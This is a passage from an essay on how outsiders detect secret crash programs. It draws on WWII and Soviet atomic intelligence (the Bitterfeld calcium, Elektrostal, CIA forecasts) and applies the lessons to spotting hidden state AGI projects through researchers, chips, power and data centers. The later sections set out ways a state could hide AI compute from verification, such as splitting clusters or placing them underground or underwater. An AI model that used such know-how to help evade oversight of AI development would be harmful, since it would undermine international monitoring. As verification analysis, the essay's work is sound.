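It was reasonable to assume that a crash program to build a bomb would move leading scientists. Germany's fission researchers could stay in their own institutes, with Paul Harteck in Hamburg and Klaus Clusius in Munich, because they were only doing research. Such a program would have had to send many of them to work at large plants.

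Houghton writes that the British had found no link between the scientists, the raw materials and a large industrial effort, but kept looking for one for the rest of the war. The Americans were even more suspicious. They saw that prominent Germans were still publishing on atomic physics and isotope separation, and concluded that the Nazis were allowing this to deceive them. That suspicion was more reasonable about papers than about lecture lists, because hundreds of students would notice a false lecture list.

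### The American watch on Heisenberg

The Americans began later. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that he had no indication of how far the enemy program had got and had taken no definite steps to find out, according to Preston (2016), in *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*. The Americans did have alarming hearsay. In May 1940 the *New York Times* had reported that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop all other research and work on uranium. That summer an American colonel who had accompanied the German army into France told the chemist Harold Urey that a German officer there had been trying to recruit French physicists, and had explained that all the German ones were busy with atomic research. Both stories were about where physicists were and what they were doing, which could have been checked against a lecture list.

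American physicists also passed on news from colleagues in Europe, through a network that Houghton calls the "scientific underground". Its reports were more reliable about where people were than about what they were doing. In June 1942 Leo Szilard warned that the Germans might already have a chain reaction. The claim had passed from a German physicist to his son, and then to a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, and it was false. That October, news that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich in December reached America through a chain about as long, and it was true. A technical claim is harder to pass on correctly than a date and a place, because one misunderstood detail can make it wrong.

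Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had emigrated from Europe, first thought of sending someone to talk to Heisenberg during his Zurich visit, but any questions about a bomb would have revealed that the Allies were building one. They then proposed that Weisskopf go there and kidnap him. Bush passed the proposal to the military, which rejected it. Weisskopf later called the plan "harebrained". That December, Bush reported that "almost no real information is available" about the German work and guessed that Germany might be six months to a year ahead.

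The search became more systematic after General Groves took over atomic intelligence in 1943. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory designing the American bombs, gave Groves's staff a list of leading German scientists and urged them to find out the "whereabouts and activities" of the specialists a program would need. In January 1944 Groves sent Major Horace Calvert to London, where his team questioned refugees and read German newspapers and physics journals. At first the team could not account for most of the prominent nuclear scientists, including Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. They eventually found recent addresses for most of the people they were interested in.

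"Unaccounted for" meant that Calvert's team had not found these men, not that it knew they had left their posts. Some of them had moved by then, but this was weak evidence of a crash program, because Allied bombing was driving research institutes out of Berlin and into small towns.

In December 1944 Heisenberg came to lecture in Zurich again. This time the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime spy agency, sent Moe Berg, a former catcher for the Boston Red Sox. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Baseball Player-Turned-Spy Who Went Undercover*, Berg posed as a Swiss physics student and sat in the small audience with a pistol in his pocket. Accounts of his orders differ. The Nuclear Museum writes that he was to shoot Heisenberg if there was any indication that the Germans were working on a bomb. *From the Discovery of Nuclear Fission to the Atomic Bomb* states that he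 was to do so only if Heisenberg was developing one successfully. Heisenberg was a leader of German fission research, so under the looser orders Berg could have killed him over a crash program that did not exist.

Heisenberg spoke about S-matrix theory, which describes how particles scatter off each other and has nothing to do with bombs, and Berg never fired. According to Spyscape's *Baseball’s Moe Berg*, Berg then got himself invited to a dinner for Heisenberg. The two men chatted as they walked through Zurich at night, according to *The Heisenberg Uncertainty* (Wise, 1993).

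Heisenberg's trip to Zurich suggested that he was not running a crash bomb program. The head of such a program would have had little time to develop S-matrix theory, as Heisenberg had during the war, and his government would have been reckless to let him visit a neutral city full of foreign agents. Groves would probably not have let Oppenheimer give a talk there that month. Heisenberg's silence about a bomb in his lecture meant very little, since nobody running a secret program would have mentioned one. He had already lectured in Copenhagen, Budapest, Zurich, the Netherlands and Krakow since 1941, so the Allies could have drawn the same conclusion from his travel well before Berg went to hear him.

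Meeting a traveling scientist can also mislead. Niels Bohr talked to Heisenberg in Copenhagen in September 1941 and came away convinced that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

### Hiding the people

A government that knows its scientists are being watched can give its rival the names of decoys, as Groves did when he had captured German agents report on unimportant physicists. It can also leave famous scientists in their jobs and use them part-time. A lecture list published once a semester will not reveal that a professor who teaches on Mondays spends the rest of the week on a weapon. The list will also be months out of date if the government has only just made its decision.

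A more basic weakness of a watch list is that it contains people who are already famous. An army engineer ran the Manhattan Project, and many of its scientists were too young to have appeared on any foreign list. Richard Feynman was 24 when he went to work at Los Alamos. Yet Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who later searched Europe for German nuclear work, wrote that only Heisenberg could be "the brains of a German uranium project", and many American physicists assumed the same.

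American physicists advised Groves's staff to look for connections between scientists, engineers and industrial staff. A physicist who leaves his university may be doing any kind of war work, but if he starts meeting regularly with the engineers of a large chemical company, he may be planning a plant. Such meetings are better evidence of a crash program than his departure alone, because ordinary research rarely requires them. Scientists can also reveal their location after they move, as some Germans did when they wrote home from the Soviet Union after the war.

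### Travel limits and job changes in AI

The modern equivalent of Peierls's lecture list is easy to assemble, because AI researchers list their employers on their papers and online profiles and speak at conferences. Some have recently become less free to travel.

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might give away secrets, or that the Americans might detain them to gain leverage over China. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, a hedge fund, was holding their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed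 the company's sale to Meta.

All of this shows that Beijing values AI expertise and wants to keep it, but it is much weaker evidence of a crash program. A government that only feared losing talent would act in much the same way, and the sale is an obvious explanation for the Manus case. If such travel limits were twice as likely with a crash program as without one, they would raise the estimated probability of such a program from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

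Knowing whom a travel limit covers and which countries it bars can make it more informative. Fear of arrest explains a ban on visiting the United States, but not one on visiting countries friendly to China. A limit that suddenly covered junior engineers at several competing companies, wherever they wanted to go, would be more worrying, especially if those engineers also stopped appearing at conferences inside China.

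American researchers change jobs so often that a single move is weak evidence of a secret project. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors, with some offers reportedly worth more than $100 million. Money caused these moves, but an outsider who saw only the departures might have suspected a secret project. It would be unusual, however, for several senior people to leave and not turn up anywhere else.

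People can easily work for the state without leaving their companies, and they can do so openly. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as reserve officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product, and all four kept their jobs. The Army announced the appointments, so they were hardly a sign of a secret program.

### China's secret chip machine

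The best recent test of this method is China's effort to build the machines that make AI chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to etch tiny circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a usable chip. The government was aiming to make usable chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

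China's EUV project comes close to the definition of a crash program. The country's wish to make its own advanced chips was public and one of President Xi Jinping's highest priorities, but the EUV work was secret. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across China. Huawei's chip teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week.

Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the project took unusual care to hide their presence from outsiders. One recruit received an identification card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names.

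The choice of recruits also helped hide the project. Many were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, and a retired engineer's absence draws less attention than a current employee's disappearance. European privacy laws also limited ASML's ability to track former employees. About 100 recent graduates, who would not have been on any watch list of leading specialists, were disassembling and reassembling parts from older machines.

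Still, the recruitment left traces. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), according to policy documents. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML staff in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. One state institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website.

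An outsider could have concluded from these traces that China was working hard on EUV, but not that it had a prototype. The prototype was already running in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The secret came out because people who knew about the project talked to Reuters. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quoted a China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities had suffered a "massive security failure".

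The public records were more useful once reporters knew what to look for. In a 2026 story on China's simpler chipmaking machines, Reuters used corporate and recruitment records to show that two little-known companies shared an address in Shanghai.

### Would a secret American project empty the AI companies?

People who discuss AI online sometimes argue that the United States has no secret AGI project, because the top researchers are still in public view. This is essentially Peierls's argument, and it is good evidence against a project modeled on Los Alamos, with the best people gathered at a remote government site. If dozens of well-known researchers had gone to such a site, their colleagues, competitors and followers would have noticed within weeks.

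Scientists' movements are a weaker sign of a crash program for AGI than for nuclear weapons, because an AGI project has much less reason to move anyone. In 1942 no university had a plant that could make bomb material, so the physicists had to go where the government built one. The leading AI companies already have the researchers, computers and models. A government could give one of them money, chips and secret orders, and its staff would keep working in the same offices. Observers would be about as likely to find them there with a crash program as without one.

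Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret American crash program at 10 percent: 3 percent for a separate site and 7 percent for a project inside the companies. The top researchers would have a 10 percent chance of staying visible if there were a separate site, and a 95 percent chance otherwise. If the analyst sees that they are still visible, the chance of a separate site falls from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, but the total chance of a program falls only from 10 percent to 7.5 percent.

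"Visible" is also a looser standard than the one Peierls used. A lecture course takes hours of a professor's time every week, and his students can check that he is there, whereas a researcher can post online or speak at a conference and still spend nearly all her time on secret work. Heisenberg was visible in this looser sense throughout the war.

The apparent confusion about AI among members of Congress, which some people also cite, is weak evidence that the government has no secret project, since most of them would not be told about one. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing on the Manhattan Project until after he became president.

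Inside a company, changes in who works with whom might reveal more than departures. Many top researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and secret government work normally requires citizenship and a security clearance. A company that took on such work might have to move some of its best people to other teams, and they would probably work out why. But the government can make exceptions, as it did for Enrico Fermi, who was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, while he was planning the first reactor.

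The number of people a project needs may also be falling. METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that a future project could do more with a smaller team, which would be easier to hide. The project would still need an enormous number of chips and the electricity to run them.

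## Materials, factories and electric power

A government running a crash program can keep its research out of the journals and leave its famous scientists at their posts, but it still has to buy materials in amounts that laboratory research never uses. The people who make, pack and ship those materials see the orders. How much a rival can learn from an order depends mostly on who else buys the same thing. In 1946, for example, a factory in East Germany began making a product that hardly anyone but a bomb program would have wanted.

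### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin, unprompted, that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Every afternoon a truck took it to Berlin in boxes labeled for Zaporozhe, in Ukraine. He believed calcium was a "slowing agent" used in making atomic explosives.

The informant was wrong about what the calcium was for, but Henry Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973), calls the tip the lead his office had been waiting for. Lowenhaupt worked in the Manhattan Project's atomic intelligence section, which was then moving to the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner. He and his colleagues knew that calcium removes oxygen or fluorine from uranium compounds, leaving uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor that makes plutonium. During the war,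 the Berlin company Auer had used calcium to make uranium metal for the Uranverein, a loose group of German institutes that worked on fission. Auer's uranium expert, Nikolaus Riehl, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues by June 1945.

The section had to find out whether the story was true, and then whether anyone might want that much calcium for something else. It had confirmed the story by mid-January 1947 and went on to question other Bitterfeld engineers, some of whom had fled west. The Soviet order was for 30 tons a month, about twice the rate in the tip, and the plant had to distill the calcium to make it pure enough.

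The survey of other uses took longer. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95 percent pure calcium metal, which two companies used to remove the last traces of oxygen and nitrogen from radio tubes. It had also made about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railroad bearings, and the German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States, manufacturers made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium metal a year for non-atomic uses. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) gives this figure as total American output, which is probably too low, because Lowenhaupt reports that Union Carbide sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission. The British ran their own survey in Britain and on the continent to make sure that the order wasn't a false lead.

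The calcium's purity mattered as much as its quantity. German industry had used calcium by the ton, so an order for 30 tons of ordinary calcium might only have been for railroad bearings. But nobody in German industry had needed 30 tons a month of calcium so pure that it had to be distilled. Making reactor fuel does require such pure calcium, because even minute amounts of some impurities absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. Boron is the worst of these impurities, and the Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of it. The order therefore had a very high likelihood ratio, because it made very little sense unless the Soviets were building large reactors.

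In mid-1947 a Bitterfeld engineer who had already helped the British also sold the US Army his research papers on distilling calcium. The Army got samples of the calcium too and had them analyzed by Frank Spedding, an Iowa metallurgist and one of the leading experts on making uranium metal. By late 1947 he had found the distilled calcium good enough for American reactors.

### Following the calcium to Elektrostal

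The analysts still had to work out where the calcium was going. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967), describes how British and American intelligence opened the letters that German scientists in the Soviet Union wrote home. Riehl's team all used the same Moscow post-office box, which showed that they were still together. Then, in October 1946, Riehl sent his former secretary a letter postmarked Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow.

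The next evidence came from Adolf Krebs, another German scientist, whom Soviet officers had flown to Moscow for a job interview without asking him first. He met Riehl at Elektrostal but turned down the job, and the Soviets let him go home to East Germany. He promptly fled to the West and later told the Americans that Riehl was producing uranium at Elektrostal "on a production scale". American analysts then searched their files for Elektrostal and found a British report that three railroad cars of uranium ore had gone there from Czechoslovakia. Finally, a source with access to the Bitterfeld plant's records produced a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947.

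A uranium expert, uranium ore and reactor-grade calcium had all gone to the same town, and it is hard to think of another reason to bring them together. The evidence also came from largely unrelated sources, so an analyst could come much closer to multiplying the likelihood ratios. A single secrecy rule can both keep research out of journals and keep scientists away from conferences, but it would not produce a postmark, an ore shipment and a freight document that all pointed to Elektrostal.

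The analysts were somewhat lucky to settle on Elektrostal. Over the next few years sources named at least half a dozen other destinations, including Leningrad, Kiev and Magnitogorsk. The original tip had named Zaporozhe, which turned out to be where the Soviets were sending equipment from a magnesium plant.

Soviet censors soon cut the letters heavily, but British analysts still learned a great deal from them. In 1951 they were trying to locate a group of German biophysicists whose letters home contained little but remarks about the weather. The analysts compared each remark with that day's weather charts and marked the parts of the country that fitted. After about a dozen charts, only one stretch of the Ural Mountains was left. One letter also described a train journey that included a night in a large town and then five more hours by rail. Using timetables, the analysts ruled out every likely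 station except Kyshtym, which was near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

### From calcium to uranium

It takes two atoms of calcium to free one atom of uranium:

UF₄ + 2 Ca → U + 2 CaF₂

Freeing one uranium atom, which weighs about 238 units, takes two calcium atoms, which together weigh about 80, so a ton of calcium can free at most 2.97 tons of uranium. Thirty tons of calcium a month could produce no more than about 89 tons. Real plants produce less because they lose some calcium in distillation and never use the rest perfectly. For a matching plant that the Soviets planned to build at home, analysts assumed 25 tons of distilled calcium a month and estimated that this would yield 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal.

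Sixty tons of uranium a month is 720 tons a year. The analysts later estimated that two reactors like those at Hanford, the American plutonium site in Washington State, would need about 200 tons for their first loading and 500 tons a year after that. Each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so 500 tons would yield 100 to 200 kilograms a year. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. No research project needs uranium on that scale, so the calcium was strong evidence that the Soviet government had decided to build bombs.

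The calcium order was a late sign, though. Stalin created the Special Committee to build a bomb in August 1945. The order to expand calcium production to 30 tons a month came in April 1946, and the Americans heard about it in December, 16 months after Stalin's decision. From the dates of the orders, analysts inferred that the Soviets had decided around January 1946 to use factories in the occupied countries. They also inferred, wrongly, that the Soviets had no coordinated plan in August 1945.

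Once Western governments knew about the order, they tried to obstruct it. The American command in Germany stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and special steel that the calcium plant needed, although Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much this slowed the Soviets. In 1948 Eric Welsh, the British intelligence officer who had organized the sabotage of Norway's heavy-water plant during the war, proposed contaminating the calcium with boron. An American colleague suggested boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, because a much smaller amount would be enough and chemists at the plant would be less likely to notice it. The Americans supplied the material and the British got it to Bitterfeld.

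Then the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year, and Welsh's agent refused to put enough boron into the undistilled metal because he thought he would be caught. The analysts decided that the Soviets had probably started their own distillation plant at home, and Lowenhaupt still thought so in 1973. A program can stop buying a material because it has learned to make it, though an outsider might take the halt as a sign that the program is in trouble.

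### Why the CIA set the calcium aside

On 1 June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to indicate two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which was not enough for reactors that large. At 60 tons of metal a month, the oxide would have lasted about seven months and the whole supply less than four years.

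Either the Soviets had ordered far more calcium than they could use, or they had more uranium than the Americans thought. The analysts kept their ore estimate and concluded that the Soviet program was not going well.

The ore estimate rested on prewar geological surveys. According to Steury, the Soviet Union had no ore remotely as rich as the best Western supplies, and the United States and Britain had moved quickly to control the good foreign sources. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence. They also built up a vast uranium mining operation in East Germany. Some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, too little to interest a mining company. The analysts applied the same commercial standard to a crash program, even though a government that treats cost as secondary would mine such ore.

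A rough calculation suggests that the calcium order should have made even analysts who were confident in the ore estimate doubt it. Suppose they were 90 percent sure the estimate was right. If it was, the chance that Soviet planners would order this much calcium might be 5 percent, since they knew their own ore supply. If the estimate was much too low, the chance might be 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which turns odds of 1 to 9 that the estimate was much too low into 12 to 9, or a probability of 57 percent.

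Instead, the CIA's forecasts moved in the wrong direction.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last forecast in the table. Burr (2009) found in declassified records that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, when other parts of the government already knew about the test.

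The CIA had several chances to reconsider its estimates of Soviet uranium. In July 1948 it told President Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than it had supposed, but six months later it reported that it still could not revise its earlier estimates. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received enough distilled calcium to make about 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as the probable figure and 1,320 tons as the maximum. The analysts had evidence of the excess calcium but continued to rely on the ore estimate.

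The earliest date rested on a different mistake, about when the Soviets started their first reactor. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first bomb test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had only just reached the reactor stage and would match the American pace, which gave January 1950. But Kurchatov's team had started the first Soviet reactor on 25 December 1946. If the analysts had known this, the same method would have given early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test.

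The calcium orders also contained a clue to when the Soviet reactor started working. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity limits based only on theory. In February 1947 they sent much more realistic ones, because they now had a working reactor. The Americans noticed the change but attributed it to measurements on a smaller test assembly that could not sustain a chain reaction. That was a reasonable guess, and no evidence at Bitterfeld could have shown whether it was right.

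The CIA's analysts also missed what the purity the Soviets demanded implied about the type of reactor. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and a graphite reactor requires purer uranium than one moderated by heavy water. The Soviets were demanding purity good enough for graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale but did not know that they had chosen graphite. In mid-1949 the analysts still considered either type of reactor possible. Lowenhaupt suggests that they were thinking of American practice, since the United States used its very pure uranium in both.

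### Hubris or neglect?

Lowenhaupt blames the failure on hubris. He writes that nobody in his office considered that the Soviets might be planning with full knowledge of the engineering, or that the American ore estimate might be too low. His account is more believable because he was there and was criticizing his own work.

Steury, a CIA historian, suggests several other causes. One is that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been uncomfortable with the "softer" information that spies provide. This doesn't fit the calcium evidence very well, because by 1948 the British had box-by-box shipping figures from inside the plant and an American laboratory had tested the product. The ore estimate was much softer, although it came from geologists and looked scientific.

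He also argues that American experience gave analysts the wrong timetable, because the Soviets had help from spies, captured Germans and published American reports, and knew that a bomb would work. Those advantages did help, but the Soviets still took 32 months from their first reactor to their first test, almost exactly as long as the Americans. The American timetable was a good guide, but the analysts assumed too late a starting date.

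Neglect is Steury's most convincing explanation. The CIA's main analytical office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb, and the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections took up much of its attention. Neglect may explain why nobody went back to the ore figures in 1948, when the agency had begun to doubt them. Lowenhaupt's explanation better fits June 1947, when the analysts did not overlook the calcium evidence but wrote it down and dismissed it in the same paragraph.

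By mid-1947 the analysts had correctly concluded that the Soviets were trying to build large plutonium reactors. They had therefore detected the decision, which mattered most, but they misjudged how fast the Soviets could carry it out.

### Looking for traces in air and water

A reactor can also be detected without tracking orders or shipments. In 1944 General Groves asked Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Los Alamos, whether an aircraft could detect a German reactor. Alvarez proposed looking for xenon-133, a radioactive gas that fission produces. Half of it decays about every five days, so any xenon-133 in the air must come from recent fission. American bombers carried his equipment over Germany that autumn, and it detected none.

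The Americans also tested water from the Rhine. Hanford took its cooling water from the Columbia River and returned it warm and slightly radioactive, and a large German reactor might have done the same to the Rhine. The river samples showed nothing unusual, but the laboratory reported that a bottle of French wine sent with them as a joke was radioactive, and asked for more. Many harmless things are slightly radioactive, so a positive result from such a sensitive test needs a second test to rule them out.

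Finding no xenon was good evidence that no large plutonium plant was running upwind of the aircraft, but much weaker evidence against a crash program, because a uranium enrichment plant or an unfinished reactor would have released no xenon. Suppose that a German crash program had a 40 percent chance of running a large reactor by then, and that the flights had a 50 percent chance of detecting one. If the program existed, the flights would still find nothing 80 percent of the time. An analyst who had put the chance of a program at 20 percent should then have lowered it only to about 17 percent.

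After the war the US Air Force used similar methods to watch for a Soviet test. General Eisenhower gave it the job in September 1947, and Lowenhaupt credits the early work on the German scientists with persuading the Air Force to start watching two years before anyone expected a test. The network was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. It was the system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The Air Force could tolerate the false alarms because it could check each one. After this alert, further flights, rainwater samples and laboratory analysis showed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

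### How the Soviet Union hid its plants

The Soviets expected their rivals to look for factories. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed cities, deep inside the country and left off maps, where the Soviets made bomb material and warheads. In documents they called uranium "lead", "tar" or "phosphorus", with different names at different plants. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at the first plutonium site, now called Ozersk, in late 1947. After prisoners finished such a job, the authorities sent them to remote camps and kept them far from central Russia for years so they could not describe what they had built.

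The Soviets even chose the site of that first plutonium plant for secrecy. In November 1945 Kurchatov warned Beria, who ran the project, that cooling towers at the planned site would give off large clouds of steam, especially in winter. He proposed moving the plant to a lake, which could absorb the heat without towers. Others objected that pilots could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov replied that the area was full of similarly shaped lakes, and he got his way. Later the Soviets built another plutonium complex inside a mountain in Siberia.

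Even so, by 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet center that produced bomb material, mostly from aerial and satellite photographs. But it often couldn't tell what was happening inside. Analysts had fairly good figures for the electricity going into the uranium enrichment plants, but they didn't know how efficiently the plants used it, so their estimates of output were very uncertain. In 1964 the Soviets were already running a full-scale plant with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that need far less power than gaseous diffusion. Analysts judged that year that the Soviets were unlikely to be enriching much uranium with them. To protect the secret, the Soviets had said nothing when an Austrian engineer who had worked on the project went home and patented the design.

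### Chips are a poorer sign than calcium

AI's nearest equivalent to distilled calcium is the specialized chip, such as Nvidia's H100, which developers use by the thousand to train and run models. In some ways chips are easier to follow, because only a few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

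A large order for AI chips is weak evidence of a crash program because so many others buy the same chips. The Bitterfeld calcium order was for 360 tons a year, 70 to 120 times what American manufacturers made for non-atomic uses. An order for 100,000 AI chips would be only about half of 1 percent of Epoch's total for AI chips. The buyer's ordinary business would be enough to explain it, so the order would be about as likely without a crash program as with one, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

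Smuggling makes chips harder to track. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. A smuggled chip has no reliable record of who owns it, so smuggling could help supply a secret AGI project. Smuggling is still poor evidence of such a project, because Chinese companies with ordinary commercial plans also want chips they can't legally buy. China's secret chip-machine project aims to let the country make its own advanced chips. If China succeeds, foreign sales records will no longer cover most of the chips a Chinese AGI project would use.

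### How large a cluster can a state hide?

Chips also need electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that the rest of the equipment in the servers brings the total to about 130 megawatts. That is about as much as a small city uses. They also cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the power needed for the same computing from 130 megawatts to about 50.

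A data center of that size is hard to miss. Satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat, which stays unusually steady all day because the chips run constantly. A specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says outsiders can also follow construction through commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases.

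Clusters below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, start to blend in with ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and only about 3 percent of small and mid-sized commercial buildings in the United States have one, so a row of them beside a modest building looks odd. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

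The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, because it comes from one open study. In that study, a computer program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the study, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think an outsider could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

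A state could also split a large cluster into small ones. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, training one model together. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Training would be slower and more expensive because the sites must exchange data over long distances, but a government running a crash program might accept an extra cost of, say, 30 percent. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers.

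Another option is to build underground. Sensors can pick up vibrations from buried cooling machinery, but someone has to place them nearby, and the builders can dampen the vibrations. The builders would still have to get rid of the heat. They could release it into a lake, as Kurchatov did, but thermal satellites have made that riskier. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that a 150-megawatt cluster in calm water would warm the surface by about 0.7 to 2.4 degrees Celsius, which is more than the natural variation they use for comparison.

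In the open sea, the heat would be much harder to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of only 0.17 meters per second could keep the warming from a 200-megawatt cluster within natural variation. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers of the cluster to hear it, usually inside the country's territorial waters. Many ships and wind farms also make noise at the same frequency.

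Repairs would be the biggest problem for a cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule underwater. Installing the cluster would also require some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to put its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

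### What is the cluster for, and who ordered it?

Elektrostal was informative because very few projects need uranium ore, reactor-grade calcium and a uranium-metal expert in the same place. By contrast, the chips in a large AI cluster can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, and the building looks much the same from above whichever they are doing. Its electricity use is not distinctive either. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw as much as 500 megawatts, and aluminum smelters and chemical plants also run day and night.

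Training a model creates distinctive data traffic, but nearly all of it stays inside the cluster. An outsider who intercepted the cluster's internet connection might see only software updates and occasional downloads, and the operators could cut the connection.

Ownership is just as hard to interpret. A state could order a company to use its existing data centers for a secret project without changing the owner's name, the building or the power bill. Companies now build huge data centers openly, so another one would not stand out.

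Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret state project at 10 percent, then finds a new 130-megawatt data center owned by a well-known company. If such a discovery is 95 percent likely with a project and 90 percent likely without one, the estimate rises only to 10.5 percent. Now suppose the data center is inside a mountain, has its own power plant and has no identifiable owner. If the chance of finding this is 20 percent with a project and 1 percent without one, the estimate rises to 69 percent. But armed forces also bury computers for other reasons, such as codebreaking or surviving an attack. If that makes the chance of finding such a site without a project 5 percent, the estimate rises only to 31 percent.

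Even an accurate count of the chips would leave the analyst unsure how far the project had got. American analysts had the same problem when they knew how much electricity Soviet enrichment plants used but not how efficient the plants were. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips might need only about 1,100 two years later, so a rival with a secret improvement could be much further ahead than an analyst would infer from its power use.

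*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips and interviews with staff. Those methods work only if the state being watched agrees to them, and a state hiding a crash program won't. Its rivals would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, and above all on people who had worked inside the facilities.

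## Spies, defectors and leaks

Someone inside a government can report its decision directly, so outsiders don't have to infer it from physical evidence such as chips or calcium. In the autumn of 1941, spies in London told Moscow that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb, within weeks of the decision. The Soviet government took another year to order a research project and did not start a crash program until August 1945.

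### The London reports of 1941

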